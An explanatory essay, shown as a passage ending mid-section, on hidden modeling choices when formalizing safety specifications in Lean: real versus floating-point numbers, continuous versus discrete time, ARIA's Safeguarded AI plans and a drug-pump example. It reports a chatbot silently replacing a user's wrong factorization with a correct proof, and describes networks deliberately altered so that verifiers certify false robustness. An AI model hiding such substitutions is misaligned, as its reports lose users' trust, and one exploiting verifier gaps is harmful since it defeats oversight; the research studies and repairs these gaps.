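# Modeling Decisions Hidden in the Translation of Models into Formal Language

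## What formalization does, and who is expected to do it

To formalize an informal statement or model is to write it in a formal language, one whose fixed rules give every expression exactly one meaning. Programming languages are formal, and so are the logical languages in which mathematicians now write theorems for computers to check. English is not formal, and neither is most published science, where an author writes "the average load" or "for small doses" and relies on readers to supply the missing details. Mathematicians formalize long proofs because human referees miss errors. Engineers formalize the design of a chip or an aircraft controller to prove things about its behaviour. Some AI safety researchers want similar proofs about AI systems that act in the physical world, which requires a formal description of the part of the world the system can affect.

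In some of these plans, human experts choose what a scientific model contains, and AI systems write the model in formal language. This split is attractive if the writing is clerical, but less so if the AI systems have to make decisions that the experts never made and those decisions change what the finished proof establishes.

### Types, statements and proofs

A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions and theorems and a machine checks the proofs. Well-known examples include Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and PVS. Lean's main community library, Mathlib, contains ready-made definitions of the real numbers, derivatives, probability measures and much else.

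Every expression in Lean has a type, which fixes what sort of thing the expression stands for. ℕ is the type of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on; ℝ is the type of the real numbers, which include fractions and numbers such as π. Take the English sentence "some number added to itself gives 1". A translator can write it in Lean as

∃ x : ℝ, x + x = 1

where ∃ means "there exists" and the colon introduces the type of x. This is true, since x can be ½. With ℕ in place of ℝ the line is equally grammatical, and false. The English sentence has no slot for the type. Lean has one, and somebody must fill it.

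In Lean, a theorem's statement is also a type whose members are the proofs of that statement, as The Lean Language Reference's *Theorems* explains, so proving a theorem means constructing an object of that type. A proof of the line above is a pair consisting of the number ½ and a proof that ½ + ½ = 1. Users seldom build such objects by hand. They write a script of commands, Lean runs the script to produce the object, and a small program called the kernel checks the object. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an error in the rest of the software therefore cannot make the kernel accept a bad proof, and anyone who distrusts the kernel can export the object and run a separately written checker on it.

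When the kernel accepts a proof, it establishes only that the statement follows from the definitions and axioms in use. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks. A user can look for the blue check marks in the editor, then list the axioms behind the theorem (an unfinished proof shows up there as an extra axiom), then replay the stored proof through the kernel. For the strictest check, someone writes the statement in a trusted file, and a tool builds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. The manual recommends this last check for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. It lists the assumptions that remain even then, including that the person who wrote the trusted statement made no mistake.

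Before Lean existed, *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) split belief in such a proof into two questions: whether the text is a derivation in the formal system, and whether it derives the claimed theorem. Independent checkers deal with the first question, but the second needs a reader who understands both the formal and informal statements. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have proved something, warns that a user can write a complicated definition, name it TheRiemannHypothesis, and prove it without proving anything about the actual Riemann Hypothesis. A user can even redefine the natural numbers so that a trivial statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. For any theorem that Mathlib does not already state, the guide counts a Lean expert's confirmation of the match as part of verification.

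The same gap affects honest users. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write in Lean a wrong argument for a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The chatbot returned a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The Lean proof is sound, but the user's argument is still wrong, and Lean's output would not reveal the error. This substitution was in the proof and did little harm to the theorem, but a substitution in a statement or definition would change what the theorem is about.

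### The guaranteed-safe AI scheme

Proofs about AI systems depend heavily on that match, because the statement to prove concerns the physical world and nobody has a textbook version of it to compare with. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave a family of such proposals its name and a common structure with three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
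- A specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier is a program that checks whether the system meets the specification within the world model, and ideally produces a proof that others can check.

Without a world model, a proof about an AI system can only cover how its outputs relate to its inputs. Harm happens later, after an output has opened a valve or turned a car, so a proof about harm must include a description of the valves, cars and people involved.

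The resulting guarantee holds relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to account for the chance that the model is wrong. If a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then we can have at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confidence in a policy with a proof of safety. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, that lower bound is about 37 per cent. They also want the model to include two kinds of uncertainty: Bayesian, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian, which is a set of possibilities without probabilities.

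Engineers have written such models by hand for aircraft controllers. For systems entangled with economies or ecosystems, the paper questions whether hand-writing can be accurate enough. It suggests, among other options, having language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, a program whose steps include random draws. The paper ranks world models from level 0 (none at all) to level 5, and a model that machine learning helped to generate reaches level 3 if human domain experts have fully audited it. For machine-written models, the paper names predictive accuracy, or how well the model fits the world, as a main challenge. Checking how well the formal text fits the model the experts had in mind is a separate task that falls to the auditors.

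### ARIA's division of labour

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research, is trying to build a working version of this scheme. Its programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme's founding document has several versions, and the changes between them are relevant to who does the formalizing.

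Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, version 1.1 of the programme thesis, gives an example of the kind of specification he has in mind. Slightly simplified, it reads:

P( some person v is harmed with the AI controller acting, and v is not harmed with the controller doing nothing ) < 10⁻⁴

To evaluate the formula, one runs the world model under the same circumstances with and without the controller. The probability that someone comes to harm with the controller who would have been fine without it must be below one in ten thousand. The whole formula depends on two pieces of formal text, the world model and the definition of "harmed".

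The thesis assigned the writing of that text to AI models working with teams of scientists and engineers. One strand of the programme was to take pretrained models of roughly human ability and fine-tune them (train them further) until they were fluent in a new modelling language. The models would then help the teams describe the operating environment and the specifications formally. The jobs Dalrymple lists for them are to extract physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and images of charts, extract mathematical models from scientific papers, and propose patches that make inconsistent data consistent. A later text of the thesis, which has the same version number, puts translation first. There Dalrymple writes that the models are to "convert human expressed language into a formal language" and back again.

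Humans were to audit and review every patch before it entered the shared store of models and specifications, because the world model is the root of trust. A proof can come from an untrusted AI system because a checker will catch a bad one, so Dalrymple allows strongly superhuman systems to search for proofs. No checker can catch a bad description of the world, so he limits the AI systems that help write the world model to roughly human level.

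In the thesis, scientists mostly contribute knowledge of the domain and check the result, while AI systems contribute fluency in the formal language. The division is not strict, because one item on the list has AI systems conjecture mathematical models from data alone, which is scientific work.

Ammann's version 2.0, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), keeps the goal of machine-checked guarantees but changes how the programme pursues it. ARIA cancelled the technical area for fine-tuning, for which it had set aside £18 million, and moved the money into tooling: the modelling language, the software that stores and checks formal models, and the interfaces for working with them. Ammann attributes the change to the pace of frontier AI. Dalrymple had explained the decision in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), saying that general-purpose models had repeatedly exceeded his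 expectations and that he now expected many of the abilities the programme had meant to pay for to arrive "by default". The programme also gave up on a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards, and turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

This shifts more of the work to machines. "Fleets" of AI agents are now to produce formal models and proofs, while a small human team steers and audits them. Human experts still develop models with the agents, but the volume of formal text per expert rises steeply. Ammann writes that as proof search scales, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people must read these carefully, with the help of review tools that the programme is also funding.

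### Abstraction and encoding choice

An auditor of a formal model can ask whether it contains the right things, such as whether a power grid model includes the weather or an epidemic model distinguishes children from adults. These are questions of abstraction, the choice of which features of the world to include in a model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the right level of detail depends on the specification, and that a more abstract model may be easier to verify but make less accurate predictions. Judging that trade-off requires knowledge of grids or epidemics, so the plans assign it to experts.

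An encoding choice is a decision about how to represent an informal notion in a formal language when the informal text does not settle it. It comes up after the experts have decided what the model contains, when somebody writes it down. Suppose epidemiologists agree to include the number of infected people. The translator can make that a natural number or a real number. With real numbers, an epidemic can dwindle to a thousandth of a person and then flare up again, whereas with natural numbers it dies out when the last patient recovers. The epidemiologists' description, "the number of infected people falls and later rises", fits both models. A theorem that the disease never returns may hold in one and fail in the other.

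Many encoding choices are harmless. A model can store temperatures in kelvin or degrees Celsius, and as long as every formula converts them consistently, the theorems imply the same things about the weather. The claim examined here is only that some translation decisions change meaning, and that a translator can make them without contradicting anything the experts wrote.

People who build translation tools already make some of these decisions explicit. *AIProver* (2026), a system in which AI agents formalize research mathematics, includes an instruction to decide at the outset whether a statement is about natural numbers, integers, fractions or real numbers. A statement that uses the wrong kind of number does not count as faithful to the intended meaning of its source, even if it passes Lean's type check.

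*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean from Google DeepMind and several universities, also provides some evidence on how often errors originate in the informal text. It sorts unfaithful statements by whether the translator garbled a clear source, the source was correct but lacked detail, or the source was wrong. In one case of missing detail, an Erdős problem asked whether infinitely many of the numbers f(n) are free of a certain kind of repeated prime factor. After several attempts to formalize the problem, three conditions had been added that its informal wording left out.

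Such cases are a minority in that collection. Contributors have corrected 291 unfaithful statements, and two kinds of plain translation error account for 83 per cent of them, which leaves at most 17 per cent for gaps in the source. This is evidence that hidden choices are not the main source of faulty formalization. But the figure probably understates how common those choices are, because mathematicians word their problems far more precisely than engineers word requirements, and a list of corrections includes only cases that somebody noticed. Comparing the formal text with the source exposes errors but not encoding choices, which agree with the source.

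### A drug pump

A small example makes the distinction concrete. It is an invented one, and no manufacturer or regulator wrote it, but medical-device control is on the list of possible applications in both versions of ARIA's thesis. A pump infuses a drug into a patient's vein. A nurse enters the patient's weight, and an AI controller adjusts the rate of infusion as the treatment goes on. The requirement is:

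*The dose per kilogram never exceeds the limit, the drug level stays safe, and expected harm is below a bound.*

Suppose that the experts have done their part. Pharmacologists have chosen a model of how the body takes up and clears the drug. Clinicians have set the limit, the safe range and the bound, and have agreed on which injuries count as harm and how severe each one is. The abstraction is complete, and an AI system now has to write the requirement in Lean. The sentence leaves four questions open:

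1. What kind of number are the dose, the weight and the drug level? They could be real numbers, which have unlimited precision, or the rounded numbers with which the pump's processor calculates.
2. What kind of time do "never" and "stays" refer to? They could cover every instant of the treatment, or only the moments at which the controller takes a reading.
3. What is the dose per kilogram when the recorded weight is zero, as it might be if the nurse has not yet filled in the field?
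4. What does "expected" average over? An average needs probabilities, and for some of the unknowns, such as how quickly a nurse responds to an alarm at night, the experts may have none to give.

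## Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The pump's requirement did not specify what kind of number a dose is. Someone writing it in Lean would most likely pick ℝ, because pharmacologists calculate with real numbers and Mathlib has many theorems about them. But the pump's processor calculates in floating point, a system with finitely many numbers and a rule for rounding every other result to one of them. Whether a proof about real-number doses applies to the pump depends on what the program does with its rounded results.

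### How floating point stores and rounds numbers

Floating point works like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. A decimal machine that keeps three significant digits can store 1,000 and 1, but their sum, 1,001, needs four digits, so the machine rounds it to 1,000.

Processors do the same in base 2. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, describe the two usual formats. A number has the form s × 2ᵉ, where the significand s holds the digits and the exponent e sets the scale. Single precision takes 32 bits: one for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the significand. Double precision takes 64 bits, with 11 for the exponent and 52 for the significand. The leading binary digit is normally a 1 that the format leaves implicit, so the effective precision is 24 and 53 binary digits, or roughly 7 and 16 decimal ones. (Both formats also have special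 values such as infinity for results like 1/0, which belong with undefined expressions, below.)

The gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. Just above 1, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2⁻⁵² apart. Just above 2⁵³ (9,007,199,254,740,992), they are 2 apart. By default the processor rounds a result to the nearest number it can store, and if two are equally near, it picks the one whose last binary digit is 0.

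This makes the order of additions matter. Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c), as it does for real numbers. In double precision, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 falls exactly halfway between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 and the tie rule rounds it to 2⁵³. Subtracting first and adding the 1 last gives 1, which is the answer over the real numbers in either order. Programmers often do not control the order. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many arithmetic units and can combine their partial results in a different order from one run to the next.

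### Ten doses or eleven

Suppose the pump gives a drug in doses of 0.1 mg until the total reaches 1 mg. The program starts with a total of 0. As long as the total is less than 1, it gives a dose and adds 0.1 to the total.

A pump that gives 0.1 mg doses until the total reaches 1 mg stops after ten doses if the total is computed with real numbers, but gives an eleventh in double precision. The number 0.1 has no finite expansion in base 2, just as 1/3 has none in base 10, so the processor stores the nearest number it can represent, which is too large by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. Each addition then rounds the running total, which is 0.30000000000000004 after three doses, exactly 0.5 after five, 0.7999999999999999 after eight, and 0.9999999999999999 after ten. Because that is still less than 1, the pump gives another dose and the patient receives 1.1 mg.

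Two details make this fault harder to foresee. First, the stored value of 0.1 is slightly too big, so adding it ten times without rounding would give more than 1. The shortfall comes entirely from rounding the running total. Second, in single precision, which is far coarser, the total after ten doses is 1.0000001 and the pump stops on time. An engineer who tested the program in single precision and then upgraded the processor would therefore have introduced the fault by making the arithmetic more accurate.

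The error in the total is about one part in 10¹⁶, but it causes a ten per cent overdose because the program decides whether to give a whole dose by comparing the total with 1. If the program only displayed the total, nobody would notice the error.

Small changes to the example make the choice between real and floating-point numbers harmless. With doses of 0.125 mg, every running total has a short binary expansion, so floating point stores it exactly and both versions stop after eight doses. If the program counts doses as natural numbers and stops at ten, there is nothing to round. The engineers could also keep the 0.1 mg doses and tell the pump to stop once the total reaches 0.95 mg. Each double-precision addition shifts the result by at most 2⁻⁵³ of its size, so ten doses build up an error of less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The exact totals nearest the threshold, 0.9 and 1, are each 0.05 away, so rounding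 cannot move a total past the threshold, and both versions stop after ten doses.

That last argument is a small transfer result, a theorem showing that a property proved under one encoding also holds, perhaps with a margin, under another. It requires the proof about real numbers, a bound on the rounding error, and a gap wider than that bound, which a threshold of exactly 1 does not leave.

The clinicians' instruction to give 0.1 mg until the total reaches 1 mg can be formalized with either real numbers or double-precision floating-point numbers. A translator who uses real numbers gets a true theorem that the pump stops after ten doses, and the clinicians will accept it because ten is what they meant. A translator who uses double precision finds that the same statement is false, which reveals a fault in the pump that the more convenient real-number version hides.

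### The Patriot clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, partly because its software used a finite binary approximation of one tenth. The missile hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The General Accounting Office, the US Congress's audit agency, investigated the failure.

According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery's computer, a 1970s design, counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second. After the radar detected a missile, the computer calculated a "range gate", the region of the sky where the missile should appear next, and ignored everything outside it. To do this, it converted the clock's whole number into a real number of seconds, using registers of only 24 bits. The result was slightly low, and the error grew in proportion to the time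 since the computer had started. After one hour the error was 0.0034 seconds, which shifted the range gate by about 7 metres. After eight hours it was 0.0275 seconds, and the shift was 55 metres. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. By then the error was 0.3433 seconds and the shift 687 metres, so the radar looked in the wrong place.

The Army had most of the information it needed. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Project officials told GAO that the system loses a Scud at a shift of 50 per cent, which, by simple proportion, it would reach after about 20 hours. The officials had not worked out this limit at the time because they assumed that nobody ran the system that long. The designers had expected it to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in each place. The Army released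 corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have set the clock back to zero.

This account doesn't explain why the clock's accumulated error mattered, a gap that Skeel fills in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. To track a missile, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses, however long the clock has been running. If both clock readings are low by the same proportion, about one part in a million, so is their difference, and over a few seconds that error is negligible. Skeel found that programmers had modified the old software during the conflict to cope with fast missiles, adding a more accurate routine for converting the clock's count. The program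 needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The program therefore subtracted a less accurate time for one pulse from a more accurate time for the other. The errors no longer cancelled, and the difference was off by the full 0.3433 seconds.

The crude encoding of time was good enough as long as the program used it everywhere. The trouble came when one formula combined two encodings of the same quantity. Anyone who checked that formula on paper, with real numbers, would have found it correct, because both conversions are then division by ten.

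The Patriot case is evidence about number encodings, not failed proofs, because nobody had proved anything about the system. The system stored a tenth as a fixed-point number, which has a set number of digits after the point. Floating-point numbers can't store a tenth exactly in base 2 either, because its binary expansion never ends. Skeel adds that there were serious doubts that Patriot missiles could hit Scuds at all, so exact arithmetic might not have saved the barracks.

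### Why proofs use real numbers

People prove things about real numbers, even when a computer will do the work in floating point, because the proofs are simpler and more general. In the pump example, the total after n doses is n/10 over the reals. The proof is one line of induction, because n/10 + 1/10 = (n + 1)/10, and it works for every n and, with a variable in place of 1/10, for every dose size. In double precision, the corresponding claim fails at the third dose, where the running total is not the stored version of 0.3. A proof about the double-precision program has to track each rounding individually, and this has to be repeated for each new dose size.

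Other familiar laws fail as well. In floating point, a × (b + c) may differ from a × b + a × c, and (a ÷ b) × b may differ from a. Every simplification that a mathematician or an automated prover makes without thinking depends on such laws. Calculus depends on them too, and the pharmacologists' model of how the body clears a drug will be a differential equation. (Simulating that equation on a computer also means choosing a step size, which is a matter of how to encode time.)

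Rounding can even reverse the order of two results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that neural networks use to squeeze any number into the range from −1 to 1 by dividing x by |x| + 1. Over the reals, its output never falls as x rises, but in single precision it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the second input takes it above 16, where neighbouring floating-point numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16. The sum lands exactly between two of them and the processor rounds it up, so the divisor grows more than it should and the quotient drops. If the pump's controller used SoftSign, a proof over the reals could correctly show that a higher sensor reading never lowers the output, and the pump could still violate that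 property.

The real-number proof therefore loses its connection with the actual program. It describes an ideal program, impossible to run, that performs the same steps without rounding.

Replacing ℝ with floating point throughout would not solve the problem, because some of the pump's quantities are physical. A real number is a reasonable description of the drug level in the patient's blood, but the sensor's reading of that level, the recorded weight and the dose command are floating-point numbers. A careful model needs both kinds of number and a conversion at each interface between the processor and the patient. A translator who writes ℝ for everything omits those conversions, and a clinician comparing the model with the written requirement would find nothing missing.

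### Theoretical and practical soundness

Neural networks have given researchers a good way to measure the problems this causes. A network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple functions, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Most tools that verify networks treat this chain as a function on real numbers, but the networks run in floating point.

A verifier is sound if whatever it declares true is true of the object it is meant to describe. Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness, depending on what that object is. A verifier is theoretically sound if it gives correct bounds on the output the network would have with unlimited precision. It is practically sound if its bounds cover the output of the deployed network, with the number format, hardware and order of operations actually in use. If the order can vary between runs, one input may have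 several possible outputs, and the bounds of a practically sound verifier must cover them all.

Verifiers also run in floating point, and their developers often take great care to account for this. A common method is interval arithmetic, in which the verifier carries a lower and an upper bound, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The interval is then certain to contain the exact real-number result, but it may not contain the result that another machine computes. For example, adding 2⁵³, −2⁵³ and 1 in that order requires no rounding, so interval arithmetic returns the interval from 1 to 1. This interval contains the exact result, but not the 0 that a machine gets if it adds 1 to 2⁵³ first.

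Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen under any fixed rounding rule if the deployed network may add its numbers in any order. They also prove that when the order is known and never changes, interval arithmetic that follows the same order covers the deployed output. Otherwise, the verifier would have to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Sorting the numbers by size does not find it, and they conjecture that the general problem is NP-hard, which would mean that an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

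To test whether existing tools have this weakness, they altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the machine running it. With the same weights, one altered network classified 98.11 per cent of its test images correctly in one precision and 0.11 per cent in the other. They then ran eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on the altered networks. Some configurations detected some of the alterations, but none was practically sound, because every one certified as safe some images that a deployed network could misclassify.

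The experiment shows that such networks exist and that verifiers miss them, but it does not show that ordinary training produces them. An attacker had to design them, and the hardest one to detect did not misbehave in any of the eight software and hardware environments where Szász and colleagues ran it. They offer no fix, but they expect that a practically sound verifier will have to make strong assumptions about the machine that runs the network.

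### False certificates from a verified certifier

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) asked how much rounding affects the robustness of networks that nobody has tampered with, and then built the kind of repair that was missing. A network's classification of an image is robust at radius ε if the network gives the same class to every image within distance ε of it.

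One fast way to prove robustness uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving a function's input by a distance d changes its output by at most L × d. Here the function's output is the margin, the network's score for the winning class minus its score for a rival. If the margin at an image is greater than L × ε for every rival, no image within a distance ε can reduce the margin to zero, and the certifier issues a certificate. For example, if L is 5 and ε is 0.3, a margin of 2 can fall by at most 1.5, so the image passes.

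Tobler and colleagues had built and formally verified a certifier of this type. It calculates in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own, but its guarantee assumes that the network also calculates exactly. The certifier uses one value of L for all inputs, which usually overstates how fast the margin falls. That overestimate might have been large enough to cover the network's rounding errors.

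Murray tested three single-precision networks that recognised handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and objects in small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). A first search, which could use any inputs that single precision can represent, found false certificates for all three. In each case, the certifier declared an image robust within a certain radius, but the network as it runs gave a different class to another image within that radius. The search stopped after 30 cases per network. The radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far smaller than any disturbance that people worry about. They shrank to between 10⁻¹⁶ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision and grew to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic.

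A second search covered the cases that a user of the certifier would care about: actual test images, ordinary pixel values and the standard radii for the three networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141). It found no false certificates. Rounding errors in these networks are very small, and most images pass the check by a wide margin. Murray concludes that the certifier is sound in practice for these networks, inputs and radii, but only because the rounding errors are small, which the certifier does not check.

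In a third experiment, an attacker controlled the network's weights. Murray altered the digit network so that its rounding errors became about a million times larger, while the values the certifier uses stayed almost the same. The altered network still classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, down from 98.40 per cent. The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius, but for 24 of those the search found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. The search also refuted 204 certificates (2.5 per cent) for the altered clothing network and 370 (7.9 per cent) for the altered photograph network. The search does not find every case, so the true numbers may be higher.

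In all three experiments, the theorem behind the certifier was true and the machine-checked proof was valid. Modeling the program's floating-point numbers as real numbers appears to have made no difference for ordinary networks at useful radii, but it made some of the certificates false for the altered networks. Reasoning within the real-number model could not distinguish the two cases.

### Carrying the proof across

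Choosing a larger L to allow for rounding does not fix the certifier. Rounding can make the outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are, so the running network is not a Lipschitz function. Murray keeps the real-number proof and adds a second proof about the distance between the real-number network and the running one.

The starting point is a standard model of a single operation. If the exact result of an addition or multiplication is r, the processor returns

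r × (1 + δ) + η

where δ is at most 2⁻²⁴ in size for single precision, and η is a minute correction for results very close to zero. From this Murray derives a bound for each layer of the network in turn. Write D for the greatest possible distance between the exact and the computed values after a given layer. Then

D(this layer) = α × D(previous layer) + β

Here α measures how much the layer can magnify an incoming error, and β is the rounding error that the layer adds. β grows with the size of the numbers passing through. D is 0 before the first layer because the running network uses its input exactly. The model fails if a number grows too large for the format, so at each layer the certifier first checks that this cannot happen.

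The last step joins the two proofs. Let m be the exact margin and m̂ the margin that the running network computes. Let E₀ be the bound on their difference at the original image x, and E₁ the bound on their difference anywhere within ε of it. For any image x′ within that distance:

- m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₁, by the rounding bound near x;
- m(x′) ≥ m(x) − Lε, by the real-number proof;
- m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − E₀, by the rounding bound at x.

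Together these give m̂(x′) ≥ m̂(x) − Lε − E₀ − E₁. If the right-hand side is above zero for every rival class, the running network gives the same answer for x′ as for x. In the earlier example, with a computed margin of 2 and an Lε of 1.5, the image passes only if the two rounding bounds add up to less than 0.5.

This is the same issue as the 0.95 mg threshold, on a larger scale. The result proved for real numbers also holds in floating point wherever the margin exceeds the possible rounding error. Murray developed the proofs with the help of AI tools and checked them with the proof assistant Rocq.

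The drawback is that some images pass the old check but fail the new one. Murray measured this on six networks. The worst-case version of the check uses only the bounds above. The measured version also runs the network in double precision before deployment to measure its rounding errors, and tightens the bounds accordingly. The figures are percentages of test inputs with a certificate.

| Task | Real arithmetic assumed | Worst-case rounding bound | Measured rounding bound |
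|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

For most of these tasks the loss is small, and measurement recovers much of it. The exception is the photographs, where the loss is 27 percentage points under the worst-case bound. The 62-class character network has the same architecture and loses about one point, so network size does not explain the difference. Murray attributes it to the task. The photographs are large inputs compared with the disturbance the certificate has to cover, and the rounding bound grows with the size of the input while the real-number allowance Lε does not. The new certifier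 rejects every false certificate the searches had found, and it issues none at all for the altered networks at the standard radii. It takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop.

Rounding can also introduce errors into the certifier's own calculations. To compute L, Tobler and colleagues used exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the first layer of the photograph network. Murray does most of this calculation in double precision and adds a proved bound on its rounding error, the same technique used for the network's rounding error. This takes about 20 seconds for the whole network.

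A careless treatment of rounding can lose far more useful certificates than Murray's does. ERAN, an older tool that can account for floating point, retained only 7.3 per cent of the useful certificates it would issue for the photograph network under real arithmetic, and 1.3 per cent for the 47-class characters. Murray's measured version retained 76.6 and 98.3 per cent respectively. ERAN adds an allowance for rounding to every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound, whereas Murray's method subtracts a single allowance from the margin.

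The repair covers only standard rounding in a declared format, and only simple networks whose activation functions introduce no rounding, which excludes smooth ones such as the hyperbolic tangent. The error bound holds for any order of addition, which solves part of the problem that Szász and colleagues raised, but it does not cover hardware that fuses several operations into one or otherwise departs from the standard. Murray ran the networks with a plain numerical library because a popular machine-learning package rounds very small single-precision numbers to zero. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified, although its output exactly matches that of Tobler and colleagues' verified program when rounding is ignored.

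### Verifying the program itself

Another way to close the gap is to verify the program that runs instead of the real-number network. Software verifiers already do this for ordinary code, bit by bit, using the processor's rounding rules. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading verifiers on 912 short C programs. Each program contained an activation function, a layer or a whole network of up to 170,000 parameters, along with a property they already knew to be true or false.

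On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs, an incorrect one on 3 per cent, and none on the rest. When a verifier did reach a verdict, it was wrong about one time in five, which is too often to rely on it for establishing safety. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Some of the difficulty might have come from mathematical functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose exact behaviour the C language leaves to each system, but supplying explicit code for these functions helped little. Most of the tools improved dramatically between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark was released, and have improved more moderately since the larger version came out in late 2025. Murray's indirect method, which goes through the real numbers, still handles larger networks than direct verification does.

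Dalrymple's programme thesis for ARIA requires a modelling language that can express neural networks, and says this is no problem for the theory because networks are "semantically just continuous functions". This is true of the network as mathematicians define it, with the usual activation functions. But the program that runs computes a different function, whose output changes in jumps, and Murray's false certificates come from that difference.

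Dalrymple did see a gap between the two. The same document sets a stretch goal for the programme's software of compiling a network into a package with high assurance of "correctly implementing the exact mathematical function which was verified". If that function is defined on the real numbers, no floating-point program can literally meet this goal. The goal becomes achievable if the verified function is already the floating-point one, an approach the software verifiers are struggling with, or if "implementing" allows for a proved margin of error, as Murray's method does. These options involve different theorems with different drawbacks, and a translator would have to pick one. The file format also limits what is possible. Dalrymple suggests building on ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, but Manino and colleagues note that ONNX files omit the implementation details that floating-point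 verification needs.

In the current version of the thesis, Ammann repeats that a neural network is a continuous function and says that expressing it is more a practical challenge than a semantic one. The plans for the programme's infrastructure no longer include the compiling goal. Under the heading of trust between organisations, the thesis does include the related concern that someone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it pertains to the system in question "and not some other system". Computer scientists have long worked on this problem under the name proof-carrying code, in which the proof travels with the executable program. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, proposes extending the idea to programs that combine neural networks with conventional code, and describes the area as new.

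How much the gap matters depends heavily on the controller's number format. In double precision, Murray's method certified the same inputs as the real-number check, so a small double-precision controller for a pump or a power grid could have the stronger guarantee without losing any certified inputs. In 16-bit arithmetic, neither Murray's method nor ERAN certified any inputs. Manino and colleagues point out that specialised AI hardware may favour 16-bit and even 8-bit formats.

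## Continuous time and discrete time

Even after the translator has chosen real numbers for the drug level A and the limit L, "the level never exceeds the limit" can become either of these lines in Lean, where ∀ means "for all":

∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t → A t ≤ L

∀ n : ℕ, A n ≤ L

The claim covers every instant from the start of treatment if time is modeled with ℝ, but only a numbered series of steps if time is modeled with ℕ. The discrete model leaves out the patient's level between steps.

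### Four ways to represent time

A translator has four main options:

- A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes, and its solution has a value at every instant.
- A fixed-step model has a starting value and a rule for getting from each value to the next, with equal intervals between them.
- An event sequence lists what happens and when. Alur and Dill, in *A Theory of Timed Automata*, attach a real-valued time to each event, so a pump's record might read: dose at 0 hours, alarm at 1.3, nurse's response at 1.35.
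- A hybrid model combines flow and jumps. The drug level follows a differential equation between injections, and each injection makes it jump.

An ordinary description often fits both a discrete-time and a continuous-time model. For example, "the body clears 20 per cent of the drug per minute" could mean a rule with one-minute steps, which leaves 80 per cent of the drug after one minute and 10.7 per cent after ten. It could also mean a differential equation with a rate constant of 0.2 per minute, which leaves 81.9 per cent after one minute and 13.5 per cent after ten. The differential equation therefore leaves about a quarter more drug after ten minutes.

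### A steady infusion

Suppose the pump infuses the drug at a constant rate u, and the body clears it at a rate k times the amount present. If A is the amount in the body and A′ its rate of change, then

A′ = u − kA

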